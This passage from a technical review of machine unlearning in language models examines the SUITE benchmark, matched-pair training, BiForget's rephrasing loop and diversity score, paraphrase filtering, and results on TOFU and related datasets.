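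The syntactic controls are harder than the general-knowledge questions, and unlearning may first remove facts that a model barely knows. Tiers 6 to 15 are a fairer comparison because the original model's accuracy on them was nearly as low. PDU lost 29% of its correct answers on those tiers and JensUn lost 9%, so sentence form does seem to matter apart from difficulty. The effect is measured only roughly, though, because the reported averages imply just 100 syntactic controls, on which PDU lost 16 correct answers and JensUn lost 12.

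These losses occurred even though the narrow set included every forget question in its original form and in 15 variants. Rewording the forget questions therefore doesn't reliably protect harmless questions that resemble them, although Yoon and colleagues report better utility with more varied forget sets. Rewording may fail because paraphrases of a question about seconds after liftoff still mostly ask for a number of seconds after an event.

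All six methods lost most or all of tier 0, which shares both a subject and a name with the forgotten facts. The lexical controls help to separate the effects of the two. In ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", RMU's model produced gibberish every time, even when asked which carmaker produces the muscle car of that name. When the researchers wrote "challenger" with a small c, it replied "Dodge". RMU had apparently taught the model to produce gibberish in response to the capitalised word. That would also explain RMU's other results, because direct and tier 0 questions typically contain the name, while reverse and indirect questions leave it out.

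JensUn++, a method that Peleg and colleagues developed, shows a different pattern. It lost everything on tier 0 but nothing on the syntactic or lexical controls, so it suppressed the subject rather than a sentence form or a word.

Other experiments confirm that a single word can cause a failure. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) repeated Thaker and colleagues' "SARS-CoV-2" test with more methods. They unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then added the term to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Accuracy was 19% lower than the original model's after unlearning with RMU, and 28% to 58% lower with six variants of NPO, DPO and SimNPO.

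Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor attack, which trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger appears. In their account, the forget loss ties common words in the forget set to disrupted activations, so those words also disrupt harmless questions. As this account predicts, RMU's accuracy dropped further when they pushed the activations towards a longer random vector. To reduce the damage, they add random noise to the activations or outputs that the model must reproduce on retain data. This recovered 34% of the lost accuracy for RMU and between 19% and 91% for the NPO, DPO and SimNPO variants. These tests concern vocabulary, so they don't show whether the noise would protect questions that share only a sentence form.

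### Training on SUITE with matched pairs

Peleg and colleagues next trained the same methods on SUITE itself. They added reverse questions and a broader retain set, and changed the training to pair each retain question with a forget question of similar form. Each syntactic control goes with the exact forget question that supplied its wording, and each retain question with a blank goes with a forget question that also has one. They repeated forget questions until both sets had the same number of examples, 425 or 450 depending on the topic.

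A simplified calculation suggests why this might work. Suppose the gradient of the log-probability is $s + u_f$ for a forget example and $s + u_r$ for its partner, where $s$ comes from their shared wording and the $u$ terms from everything else. GradDiff lowers the first log-probability and raises the second, so the gradient of its loss on the pair is:

$$(s + u_f) - (s + u_r) = u_f - u_r$$

The shared wording cancels out, so the update can act only on what differs between the two questions. When the questions are paired at random, any cancellation happens over many steps and is less exact.

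The table gives the share of Challenger facts still known under any type of question. RMU has no unpaired result.

| Method | Narrow set | SUITE, unpaired | SUITE, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| JensUn | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| NPO | 96% | 28% | 12% |
| PDU | 92% | 72% | 36% |
| RMU | 100% | – | 100% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Pairing lowered the share for every method that had room to improve. Average accuracy on retained knowledge rose by two to three points for JensUn and JensUn++ and fell by one to three for the others. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) also found that a varied retain set works better than any single kind of neighbouring question, but it describes the standard practice of sampling one retain example per forget example as inefficient and recommends cyclic schemes. SUITE also samples one-to-one, but it chooses partners by their wording, so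 the criticism may not apply.

### How much of the gain comes from paraphrases?

Adding paraphrases can't explain any of the improvement over the narrow set, because both training sets have ten paraphrases and five blanks per forget question. The appendix has no run without them, so the experiments don't show what the paraphrases contribute. After narrow training, the models knew few facts when tested on another writer's paraphrases of the direct questions, but training on the original questions alone might have done as well.

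The breakdown by question type suggests that the gain came from training on reverse questions instead. For NPO, the share of facts known on reverse questions fell from 92% after narrow training to 0% after paired training on SUITE, while the share known on direct or indirect questions fell only from 28% to 12%. For PDU, the share fell from 92% to 24% on reverse questions and from 24% to 20% on direct or indirect questions. Most of the gain was therefore on reverse questions, which SUITE had added to the training data. No run used the broader retain set without the reverse questions, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of the reverse questions either.

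Pairing accounts for much of the rest. PDU improves by 56 points with pairing and 20 without it. NPO improves by 84 points with pairing and 68 without it.

Differences in tuning make these comparisons less certain. GradDiff's learning rate was ten times higher in the narrow run than in the SUITE run, which could by itself explain much of the damage to its retained knowledge, including the fall to 6% on the syntactic controls. The researchers also appear to have chosen settings for the narrow runs by narrow-test scores and for the SUITE runs by SUITE scores. Such choices can change the results greatly. In paired training on SUITE, GradDiff left 0% of the facts known with a retain-loss weight of 1, but 68% with 0.5 and 60% with 5.

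In ablations of three parts of the retain data, removing the syntactic controls lowered JensUn++'s average retain accuracy the most, from 50.5% to 48.5%. Peleg and colleagues take this as evidence that the controls matter. But accuracy on the syntactic controls fell only from 32% to 30%, and JensUn++ had scored 36% on them after narrow training. Removing the lexical controls raised accuracy on lexical questions from 62% to 68%. Because JensUn++ had little wording-based over-forgetting to correct, these ablations don't show how much the controls would help PDU or GradDiff. JensUn++'s clearest gain from SUITE was on tier 0, where accuracy rose from 0% to 36%, presumably because the training data now included questions about the shuttle itself.

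### Other topics and larger models

The researchers tuned every method on the Challenger topic alone, then unlearned all four topics from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Ministral-3-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, both jointly and one after another. The good Challenger results did not always carry over to the other topics. After joint unlearning with NPO, the Llama model retained 24% of the Challenger facts but 92% of the Salem facts. With GradDiff, it retained 24% and 96%. On Salem, both methods failed almost entirely on reverse questions, even though the training data included them.

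Training on syntactic controls didn't always preserve accuracy on them either. When the four topics were unlearned in sequence from Qwen3.5-9B using NPO, accuracy fell from 34% to 12% on the controls and from 89% to 70% on general knowledge.

JensUn++ did better in these tests. It trains the model to reply with a refusal such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." In half of the training cases the refusal starts at once, and in the rest it follows one or more tokens of the real answer, so the model also learns to stop after it has begun to reveal a fact. When the researchers left out these delayed refusals, the model still learned to refuse the training questions almost perfectly, with a training loss below one millionth, but it revealed the facts in response to other questions. The share of Challenger facts still known rose from 0% to 48%.

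Joint unlearning of the four topics with JensUn++ reduced measured knowledge of the facts from 95% to 8% in the Llama model, from 88% to 0% in Ministral and from 89% to 10% in Qwen. Its predecessor, JensUn, reduced it to 8%, 20% and 4%, but more than 80% of the models' replies to forget questions were then gibberish, compared with almost none after JensUn++. Two of SUITE's authors also developed JensUn, so results from a group without its own method in the comparison would be useful.

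With JensUn++, accuracy on the syntactic controls stayed within two points of the original on all three models. Accuracy fell more on facts close in meaning to the forgotten ones. On Ministral, accuracy on tier 0 fell from 39% to 23%.

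## Generating rephrased forget statements

Writing several versions of every forget statement by hand would take too long for a large request, so researchers use language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote SUITE's training paraphrases but had no other part in the unlearning. BiForget, a framework by Xu and colleagues, instead uses the *target model*, the model that will undergo unlearning. The framework generates forget sets for both domains and instances, and it relies entirely on rephrasing for instances.

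### BiForget's rephrasing loop

The loop takes a list of statements to forget and runs for a chosen maximum number of rounds:

1. Begin with an empty forget set and an empty *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the forget set for later comparison.
2. Add the next statement on the list to the forget set.
3. Insert the statement into the rephrasing prompt and have the target model write one new version.
4. Add the new version to the forget set.
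5. From the second round on, pause after every batch of statements and compare the diversity of the forget set with that of the checkpoint. Stop if the two differ by less than 0.001. Otherwise, save the current forget set as the new checkpoint.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the remaining statements, then start the next round.

The model is prompted to present the text "from a different perspective or writing style while preserving its meaning". It samples its words at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely next word, so higher temperatures produce more varied wording but also more mistakes. For example, if two words have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, the more likely word has a 91% chance at 0.6 and a 76% chance at 1.2.

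One of the 40 statements in forget01 gives the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on 8 September 1956 as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. In the first round, the loop adds this statement to the forget set. The target model might then rephrase it as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an author, was born in Kuwait City on 8 September 1956," which the loop also adds. Repeating this for the other 39 statements brings the forget set to 80 statements by the end of the round. A second round would add at most 40 more.

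The loop has no step to check that a rephrasing is correct. BiForget's procedure for domains keeps only text that a classifier assigns to the right domain, but its procedure for instances has no such filter. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling can make the meaning drift.

Even a correct rephrasing can change what the model unlearns. The invented rephrasing above moves the name from the end of the sentence to the start. A model can learn the link from name to description separately from the link from description to name, so unlearning the new sentence may do little to stop it from naming the author born in Kuwait City.

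It is also unclear how the rephrasings fit TOFU's question-and-answer format. Xu and colleagues publish one example, a two-sentence description of Al-Kuwaiti's style in the novel "Promise by the Seine", with no question. If such a text replaces only the old answer, the question keeps the wording used in training, and the model can still learn to respond to that wording alone.

### The diversity score and the stopping rule

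The score in step 5 uses SimCSE, a model that converts a sentence $x$ into an embedding $h(x)$. For a set Ω of $n$ sentences, it is the average distance between all pairs:

$$\text{Dist}(\Omega) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(h(x_i), h(x_j))\right)$$

The distance between two sentences is 0 if their embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Suppose two versions of Al-Kuwaiti's birth statement are 0.1 apart, and each is 0.5 away from a statement about his father's job. The score for the three sentences is (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.37.

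The stopping rule has no effect in a run of one round, because the checks begin in round two. The first check can't sensibly end the run either, since the checkpoint is still empty and an empty set has no average distance. Xu and colleagues nevertheless report that coverage on TOFU often settles within a single round. They explain that rephrasing makes small changes, such as substituting synonyms, which barely affect the meaning.

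Judging by the formula, the score may also settle early because most pairs compare different facts, which are far apart however they are worded. With one rephrasing for each of $N$ statements, only one pair in every $2N-1$ compares two versions of the same fact. For forget01, that is 1 in 79.

Suppose different facts are 0.5 apart on average, and rephrasing does not change those distances. The score then falls from 0.500 to 0.495 if each rephrasing is 0.1 away from its original, and to 0.494 if each is almost a copy. For the 400 statements of forget10, the drop is about 0.0005 with real rephrasings and 0.0006 with near-copies. Both are below the threshold of 0.001, so a settled score does not show that the wording has varied enough. The rule makes more sense for domains, where new text can add new facts.

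### Varied meaning and varied wording

Comparing only versions of the same fact would remove this dilution, but sentence embeddings would still be poorly suited to the task. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) distinguishes diversity of form (different wording) from diversity of content (different ideas). For the paper, crowdworkers wrote sets of sentences with varied wording, and only some of the sets also varied in content. Measures based on shared word sequences distinguished the two kinds of set poorly. Measures based on embeddings did better, though not as well as people.

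Good rephrasings of a forget statement should vary widely in form but almost not at all in content, so a diversity measure based on embeddings is likely to give them a low score. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) gives an example with two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. One set describes different situations, including a walk without the dog. The other is mostly near-paraphrases, all about the couple walking the dog in the park every morning or every evening.

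| Measure (higher means more diverse) | Different situations | Near-paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Based on shared three-word sequences | 0.486 | 0.593 |
| Based on sentence embeddings | 2.689 | 1.916 |

Zhang and colleagues consider the embedding score correct because their task calls for new content. The word-sequence score is more relevant to rephrasing a forget statement, because it can show whether the wording has changed. But they found that such measures also give high scores to nonsense, including sentences with their words shuffled, so a separate check has to establish that the meaning has stayed the same.

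### What BiForget's diversity figures mean

For the finished TOFU sets, Xu and colleagues report *remote-clique*, another measure based on the distances between items:

| Split | Authors | Original TOFU | BiForget | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forget01 | 2 | 0.4354 | 0.5471 | 0.1117 (26%) |
| forget05 | 10 | 0.5880 | 0.6416 | 0.0536 (9%) |
| forget10 | 20 | 0.5947 | 0.6344 | 0.0397 (7%) |

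Content strongly affects the score. In the original sets, going from two authors to ten raises it by 0.15, more than rephrasing does on any split. The effect of content probably also explains why rephrasing adds the most to forget01, whose 40 statements repeat the same two names and many of the same details.

The increase on forget01 is hard to reconcile with the claim that rephrasing barely affects meaning. If remote-clique is a simple average over all pairs, and each original has one rephrasing, then pairs that include a rephrasing must average about 0.58, compared with 0.44 for pairs of originals. The rephrasings have therefore moved well away from the other statements, at least in the embeddings used for this measure. Some of that movement may come from breaking up shared sentence frames, as intended, but some may come from added or altered content, which also raises the score. Comparing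 each rephrasing with its own original would help distinguish these causes.

Xu and colleagues took the remote-clique score from *DataGen* (2024), a system that uses language models to write new test and training questions, with the aim of covering varied content. Raising GPT-4's temperature from 0 to 1 increased the score from 0.683 to 0.721, and prompting with specified attributes increased it from 0.695 to 0.735. *DataGen* also removes items whose embeddings are too close together. If applied to rephrased forget statements, that filter would tend to delete the most faithful ones.

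### The argument for using the target model

Xu and colleagues support their choice of writer with a mathematical argument. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of the text that the model should forget and $q$ the distribution of the generated text. The ideal unlearning update follows $g_f$, the average gradient of the loss over $p_f$. The actual update follows $g(q)$, the average over the generated text. They assume that similar texts have similar gradients, so that two texts a distance $E$ apart have gradients that differ by at most $L$ times $E$, where $L$ is a constant. It follows that:

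$$\lVert g(q) - g_f \rVert \le L \, W_1(q, p_f)$$

$W_1$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance. If the two distributions are piles of earth, it is the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn one pile into the other. The bound comes from pairing each generated text with a real one. The gap between the two average gradients is at most the average gap between gradients within pairs, which is at most $L$ times the average distance between texts within pairs. The pairing with the smallest average distance gives the bound.

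Xu and colleagues then argue that the target model's text should be closer to $p_f$ than another model's text, because the target model learned from the data in question. This is plausible, but they assume it without proof. They conclude from this that the target model's text also gives the smaller gradient error. That does not follow, because the bound only limits how large each error can be. If the bounds are 0.2 for the target model and 0.5 for another model, the actual errors could be 0.15 and 0.05.

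The assumption about gradients is also doubtful for single facts. Changing one author's name to another may barely move a sentence's embedding, yet it can turn a statement the model has memorised into one to which it assigns very low probability. The gradients could then differ greatly, and $L$ would have to be so large that the bound would be too loose to be useful. Xu and colleagues also require the text to forget and the text to retain to be clearly separate in meaning. TOFU may not meet this condition, because its author biographies cover the same kinds of detail.

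The argument has a deeper problem when applied to instances. Xu and colleagues define $p_f$ over the text in the training data, which for a request to remove one known statement is the statement itself. An exact copy has a distance of zero, and any rephrasing increases the distance. Taken literally, the bound therefore favors copying over rephrasing. It suits domains better, because nobody can list all the relevant training text for a domain and a model has to generate a substitute. To justify rephrasing, $p_f$ would have to cover the ideal forget set, including wordings that never occurred in training. A model that learned only one wording has no obvious advantage in writing the others.

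### Evidence from Harry Potter

To test the argument, Xu and colleagues generated Harry Potter text with the target model, which had trained on the books, and with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B. They mapped the embeddings in two dimensions and measured the distance from each dataset's centre to that of the domain's keyword. The target model's text was closest, at 14.94, compared with 18.01 for Llama-3 and 19.74 for Qwen.

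The gap between the target model and Llama-3 is about 3, close to the standard deviation of 2.76 in the target model's own result across five random seeds. The map comes from t-SNE, which preserves neighbour relationships better than long distances. A more basic objection is that the text of the books scored 36.44, far worse than any of the three generated datasets, even though the mathematical argument implies that the books should be the ideal forget set. The measure seems to reward text that keeps mentioning the subject rather than text that matches what the model learned.

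The target model was a poor choice for cybersecurity, where BiForget's text was 49.37 from the domain's centre, compared with 9.00 for the official dataset. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited knowledge of the field. That limitation matters less for rephrasing, since the prompt supplies the fact, but none of these comparisons involves rephrasing individual statements.

### Does the choice of writer matter?

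Yoon and colleagues provide more direct evidence on single facts. In an approach they call *syntactic diversification*, they used GPT-4o to reword the TOFU questions that ask for authors' names. When they used Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, instead, the resulting forget set protected against relearning almost as well.

Neither of the models that wrote the paraphrases was the target model, a Llama-2-7B chat model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the target model's own paraphrases would have worked. It does show that paraphrases from other models can be effective and that a small open model can write them. The experiment had only about ten names to recover, so it could have missed a modest difference between the two paraphrasing models.

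The case for the target model is therefore mainly practical. If someone asks for their home address to be erased, sending it to an outside company for rephrasing discloses it again. Running the target model, or any other open model, locally avoids this. However, the target model has learned related facts and may insert them. When rephrasing a statement about Al-Kuwaiti's date of birth, it might also mention his French settings. An outside model has no information about him and could only invent such details. The target model's additions would do little harm in TOFU, which removes everything about an author, but they could cause over-forgetting if the request covered only one fact and the others had to be kept.

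### Filtering the questions

Yoon and colleagues asked for several paraphrases of each question and applied two filters. The meaning filter removed any version that changed the author's name, altered a relationship or added information. The similarity filter compared the versions of each question by edit distance and removed those that were too alike, such as those that differed only by swapping two words. Unlike BiForget's score, this filter compares wordings of the same fact, which need to vary.

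Rephrasing lowered the forget questions' average similarity to the same-frame relearning set from 0.4513 to 0.2241, slightly below the figure for the same-author set, so little of the shared wording can remain. This figure does not show how much the new questions differ from one another, because it measures their similarity only to questions in the old style.

The nine published examples suggest that the rephrased statements have a pattern of their own. Each describes a birth and then asks who the person was, with endings such as "do you know who they are?" and "any idea who that might be?" The wording differs, which keeps the edit similarity low, but the structure is the same. If a model can overfit to "What is the full name of the author born in", it might also overfit to a statement followed by a short question. Asking the writer for specific structures, such as a direct question, a command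 and a sentence to complete, would give more control over the variety.

The meaning filter also missed some changes in the examples. One question is about a literary figure who emerged in Tokyo in 1952, while the recorded answer gives the full date, 30 May 1952. Without the day and month, the question could fit more than one person. Another question uses "Bahrain's capital" where the answer has "Manama", so it also requires some geography.

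The answers kept their original wording. They already vary a little, from "The author's name is Hina Ameen" to longer sentences that repeat the place and date. But most of the tokens in the longer answers come from the template, and the forget loss covers the answer. Rewording only the questions therefore changes the contexts in which the model learns to suppress the template phrases, but not the phrases themselves.

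### Rewording answers and adding rules

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, reword both the questions and the answers in the forget set. Their method, ULD, trains a small assistant model to remember the forget set, then subtracts its output scores from those of the original model. The assistant has to recognise a fact in different wording, or the subtraction won't remove it. For TOFU, GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrased each question and each answer twice, in separate requests. This tripled the forget sets, from 40 to 120 pairs on forget01, from 200 to 600 on forget05 and from 400 to 1,200 on forget10.

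Paraphrasing the question and answer separately breaks the link between their wordings, and Yoon and colleagues blame that link for the focus on templates. However, the writer then rephrases each answer without seeing the question. This is fairly safe on TOFU, where most answers make sense alone, but a short answer such as "In 1956" has little to rephrase and is easy to misunderstand without its question. The prompt asks only for a paraphrase with the same meaning. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that suitable paraphrases can be hard to create for other datasets.

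Choi and colleagues gave the most detailed instructions, though their paraphrases were for testing rather than training. Besides their rules on sentence structure and copied words, they required the correct answer to stay identical and forbade adding or removing information. They also ruled out replacing a genre, profession or nationality with a related one. The average embedding similarity between original and paraphrase was 0.929, where 1 is the maximum.

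The few published examples still contain three mistakes. One original question asks for "the full name of the author" born in Taipei on 05/11/1991, and its paraphrase asks for "the complete name of the writer". The paraphrase still opens with "What is the", despite the rule about changing the sentence's structure. It also changes the date to May 11, although TOFU puts the day first in Al-Kuwaiti's birthday, and in that format this date would be 5 November. Another paraphrase asks how Hsiao Yun-Hwa "classify herself regarding gender", where "herself" already supplies a gender.

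| Source | Writer | What changes | New versions | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Target model | The statement | One per round | Diversity of the whole set |
| Yoon and colleagues | GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B | The question | Several, then filtered | Meaning and edit distance |
| Ji and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Question and answer | Two | Instruction in the prompt |
| Choi and colleagues | A GPT model | The question | One, for testing | Word overlap and embeddings |

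### How a bad rephrasing affects training

A bad paraphrase in a test produces a wrong score. In a forget set, it changes what the model unlearns. These invented versions of the question about Al-Kuwaiti's name show four common faults:

| Fault | Faulty rephrasing | Likely effect of training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed meaning | "Which author published a first book in Kuwait City on 8 September 1956?" | Suppresses the name after a question it does not answer |
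| Lost detail | "Which author was born in Kuwait City?" | May suppress correct answers about other authors from the city |
| Leaked answer | "What is the full name of Basil Mahfouz, the author born in Kuwait City on 8 September 1956?" | Discourages the model from repeating a name it has just read |
| Synonyms only | "What is the complete name of the writer born in Kuwait City, Kuwait on 08/09/1956?" | Reinforces the old question frame |

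No single score detects all four. Edit distance easily identifies the synonym swap, which has a similarity of about 0.85 to the original, but the version with the changed meaning would score better. An embedding check may reject the changed meaning, but would probably accept the synonym swap and could miss the leaked name.

A more direct check would give a separate model the original statement and ask it the rephrased question. If the statement does not support an answer, the meaning has probably changed. Asking the question without the statement can expose a leak, because a model not trained on any information about Al-Kuwaiti should not be able to supply any part of his name. Lost detail is harder to catch, since the original statement still supports an answer to a question as broad as "Which author was born in Kuwait City?" Detecting it would require comparing the original and rephrased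 questions detail by detail or searching the retain set for other people who fit.

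## What training on rephrased statements changes

Even accurate paraphrases are worth generating only if training on them removes more of a fact than training on the original statement does. Some researchers add paraphrases to the original statements, which gives the unlearning method more text and usually means more training. Others replace the original statements with paraphrases, which leaves out the wording that the model memorised best.

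### BiForget's scores on TOFU

BiForget adds its rephrasings to the originals. Xu and colleagues unlearned each TOFU split from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, once with the official forget set and once with BiForget's larger one. They used gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, RMU and OBLIVIATE, an earlier method from the same group that combines masking with distillation (training a model to imitate another model's outputs). The table gives average forget quality over five runs, with the official set's score before BiForget's.

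| Method | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 → 0.14 | 0.00 → 0.07 | 0.00 → 0.06 |
| GradDiff | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.00 → 0.06 |
| NPO | 0.27 → 0.33 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.00 → 0.07 | 0.00 → 0.07 |
| OBLIVIATE | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.05 → 0.21 | 0.81 → 0.82 |

Every score rose. Model utility changed by at most 0.02, except with gradient ascent on the larger splits, where it rose from 0.00 to 0.12 on forget05 and to 0.08 on forget10. The forget10 model's forget quality of 0.06 passes the usual threshold, but with a utility of 0.08 the model is still close to useless.

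Two measures of memorisation also improved slightly. On forget01, NPO's score for reproducing the forgotten text fell from 0.17 to 0.12, and its score for answering questions about it fell from 0.19 to 0.14. On the larger splits, three of the five methods had already reached zero with the official set. Zero may not be the ideal score, since the retrained model in the Harry Potter experiments by Xu and colleagues scored 14.3 and 28.9 out of 100 on the same two measures. Their TOFU results don't include comparable scores for a retrained model.

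### Why the gains are so uneven

OBLIVIATE gained 0.84 on forget01 and gradient ascent only 0.13, but the scale exaggerates the difference. Forget quality is a p-value, and on forget01 the gap D behind it is a number of questions out of 40. Converting the average p-values back into gaps gives these approximate figures:

| Method | Gap with the official set | Gap with BiForget's set |
|---|---|---|
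| Gradient ascent | 15 questions | 10 questions |
| GradDiff | 13 | 10 |
| NPO | 9 | 8 |
| RMU | 6 | 6 |
| OBLIVIATE | 11 | 5 |

OBLIVIATE improved by about six questions and gradient ascent by about five. RMU had no room to improve, because its p-value of 0.77 already meant the test found no difference from the retain model. For the same reason, OBLIVIATE's 0.92 is not evidence that it forgets better than RMU.

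Xu and colleagues interpret the smaller gains on larger splits as diminishing returns from synthetic text, but the scores can't establish this either. On forget10, any gap of 49 or more questions out of 400 rounds to a forget quality of 0.00, while 0.06 corresponds to a gap of about 37. So the rise from 0.00 to 0.06 could be a small improvement or a very large one. The paper also gives no spread across the five runs, so an average of 0.07 could come from one run at 0.35 and four at zero.

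OBLIVIATE's scores with the official sets are harder to explain. It reached 0.81 on forget10 but only 0.08 on forget01, although both splits use the same style of question and the test is stricter on the larger one. Perhaps 40 statements gave it too little training, and doubling them helped. Its learning rate was 30 times that of the other methods, with settings carried over from the Harry Potter experiments, so a few extra updates could have changed the model considerably. The official forget05 result does not fit this explanation well, since 200 statements produced a score of only 0.05.

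The paper does not report how many passes or updates the TOFU runs used, and such settings can matter more than the forget set. Turani, Parraga and colleagues also ran RMU on the official forget01 set in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), using a Llama model of the same size and the same learning rate and batch size. On their measure of forgetting, the model scored 0.01 before unlearning and 0.02 afterwards, compared with 0.61 for the retain model. RMU did almost nothing in their runs, but it scored well in Xu and colleagues' runs even without rephrasings.

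BiForget's gains also don't directly measure template overfitting, because the forget quality metric uses reworded versions of only TOFU's answers. Neither the main results nor the appendix includes tests on held-out rephrasings of the questions.

### Rewording the questions about authors' names

Yoon and colleagues tested more directly whether rephrasing changes what the model suppresses. They ran gradient ascent on forget05 with either the original forget set or their diversified one, in which they reworded only the questions about authors' names. They tracked leakage by unlearning step, so the two sets can be compared after the same number of updates.

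With the diversified set, the loss ratio settled near 1 instead of continuing to rise. The template-injection test, which supplies the opening words of the statement, is more informative. In this test, the model trained on the diversified set gave 30% of the names after 25 steps and none at later checkpoints, compared with about 90% for the model trained on the original set. By then, supplying the opening words revealed no more than asking the question alone.

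The diversified set also protected against relearning. After 50 steps of unlearning with it, fine-tuning on the names of other authors recovered none of the forgotten names.

General damage to the model could produce similar results, because a model that can barely answer anything will not output a name. The utility scores below show substantial damage in both cases, with the original set listed first.

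| Questions | ROUGE | Answer probability | Truth ratio | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 0.10 → 0.41 | 0.004 → 0.060 | 0.37 → 0.47 | 0.16 → 0.31 |
| Real authors | 0.26 → 0.43 | 0.37 → 0.42 | 0.58 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.49 |
| World facts | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.42 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 0.61 → 0.61 |

The average retain score nearly doubled, but only to 0.31, whereas a Llama-2-7B model trained on TOFU reproduces almost every word of the retained answers before unlearning. The model trained on the original set was more damaged than the one trained on the diversified set, yet it leaked far more names. If the utility scores come from a similar stage of training, damage alone can't explain why the diversified set worked better.

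The paper does not clearly state at which step the researchers measured utility. They attribute the improvement to faster forgetting, which requires fewer steps and so does less harm. Some of the improvement may also reflect phrasing, because retained answers use many of the same templates as forgotten ones, and ROUGE and answer probability count every word. A model that has lost those templates will score badly on retained authors even if it still knows their names.

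It is also unclear whether the new questions replaced the originals or were added to them. If the originals were replaced, the unlearning method had not seen the test questions, and the model's failure to answer them is good evidence that forgetting spread to other wording. If the originals stayed in the forget set, the test repeated training questions. In either case, the injection test took its opening words from answers that the method had trained against verbatim, so it doesn't show whether another opening, such as "This writer is called", would have elicited the name. The sample also included only about ten names.

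### New descriptions in place of the trained text

Unseen wording is central to the experiments by Wu and colleagues. Besides varying how models learned a fact, they varied the text used to remove it:

- the exact text from fine-tuning;
- one new description of the fact;
- three new descriptions.

The new descriptions replaced the trained text entirely. The table covers models that had learned each fact from a single description. It gives the rescaled area for unseen paraphrases. A value above 0.5 means the model lost the target facts faster than other facts.

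| Model and dataset | Method | Trained text | One new description | Three new descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Eval-DU+ | Gradient ascent | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Llama3-8B, Eval-DU+ | Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B, Eval-DU+ | Gradient ascent | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Llama2-7B, TOFU+ | Gradient ascent | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Llama2-7B, Eval-DU+ | Task vectors | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
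| Llama3-8B, Eval-DU+ | Task vectors | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Gemma2-2B, Eval-DU+ | Task vectors | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Llama2-7B, TOFU+ | Task vectors | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Unlearning with three new descriptions worked better than unlearning with the trained text in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was gradient ascent on TOFU+, where the model gave unseen paraphrases a probability of only 0.12 before unlearning, so there was little knowledge to remove.

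Gradient ascent with one new description differs from gradient ascent on the trained text only in wording, since both use the same number of texts and the same range of update steps. On Eval-DU+, the new wording raised the area by 0.03 to 0.05 on all three models. One possible reason is that the model already predicts the memorised sentence with near certainty, so that sentence initially gives gradient ascent a weaker signal than a less familiar description does. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

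When the test used the trained wording instead of unseen paraphrases, unlearning with the trained text did better than replacing it with three new descriptions in five of the eight comparisons. The largest difference was for gradient ascent on TOFU+, where the area was 0.90 with the trained text and 0.61 with three new descriptions. Someone who wants a fact deleted would want neither the memorised sentence nor its paraphrases to retrieve it. Training on both would be the natural next step, but none of the experiments did this.

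The benefit was smaller for models that had learned each fact from three descriptions. Here the trained text also consisted of three descriptions, so the comparison used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar sentences. The new descriptions did better on unseen paraphrases in five of eight comparisons, with differences from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.09. If a fact appeared on many web pages, a model may have learned it in many wordings already, and extra paraphrases might then add little.

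The differences are modest, and the published tables don't report the spread over repeated runs. Without rescaling, replacing the trained text with three new descriptions never raised the area by more than 0.03 for models that had learned one description. The experiments also didn't include a retrained model for comparison, so they show which text removes target facts more selectively but not how close any result comes to the ideal.

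### An assistant model that has to recognise paraphrases

ULD, the 2024 method by Ji and colleagues, needs paraphrases for a different reason. For each possible next token, it subtracts the score of an assistant model, which has learned the forget set, from the original model's score:

$$l_{\text{unlearned}} = l_{\text{original}} - \alpha\, l_{\text{assistant}}$$

Here $l$ is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities, and α sets the strength of forgetting. The assistant consists of the first few layers of the original model, such as 8 of the 32 in Llama-2-7B, plus a small number of added trainable weights. Training pushes the assistant to score all tokens equally on the retain set. Subtracting the same amount from every token's score does not change the probabilities, so the original model's answers about retained authors stay the same.

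In an invented example with α = 1, the original model gives the correct name a score of 5 and the only alternative a score of 0, so the correct name has a probability of about 99%. If the assistant can answer the question, it might score the two names 6 and 0. Subtracting these from the original scores leaves –1 and 0, and the correct name's probability falls to about 27%. If the assistant can't answer a reworded version, it may give both names the same score. Subtraction then leaves the gap between them at 5, and the probability stays at about 99%.

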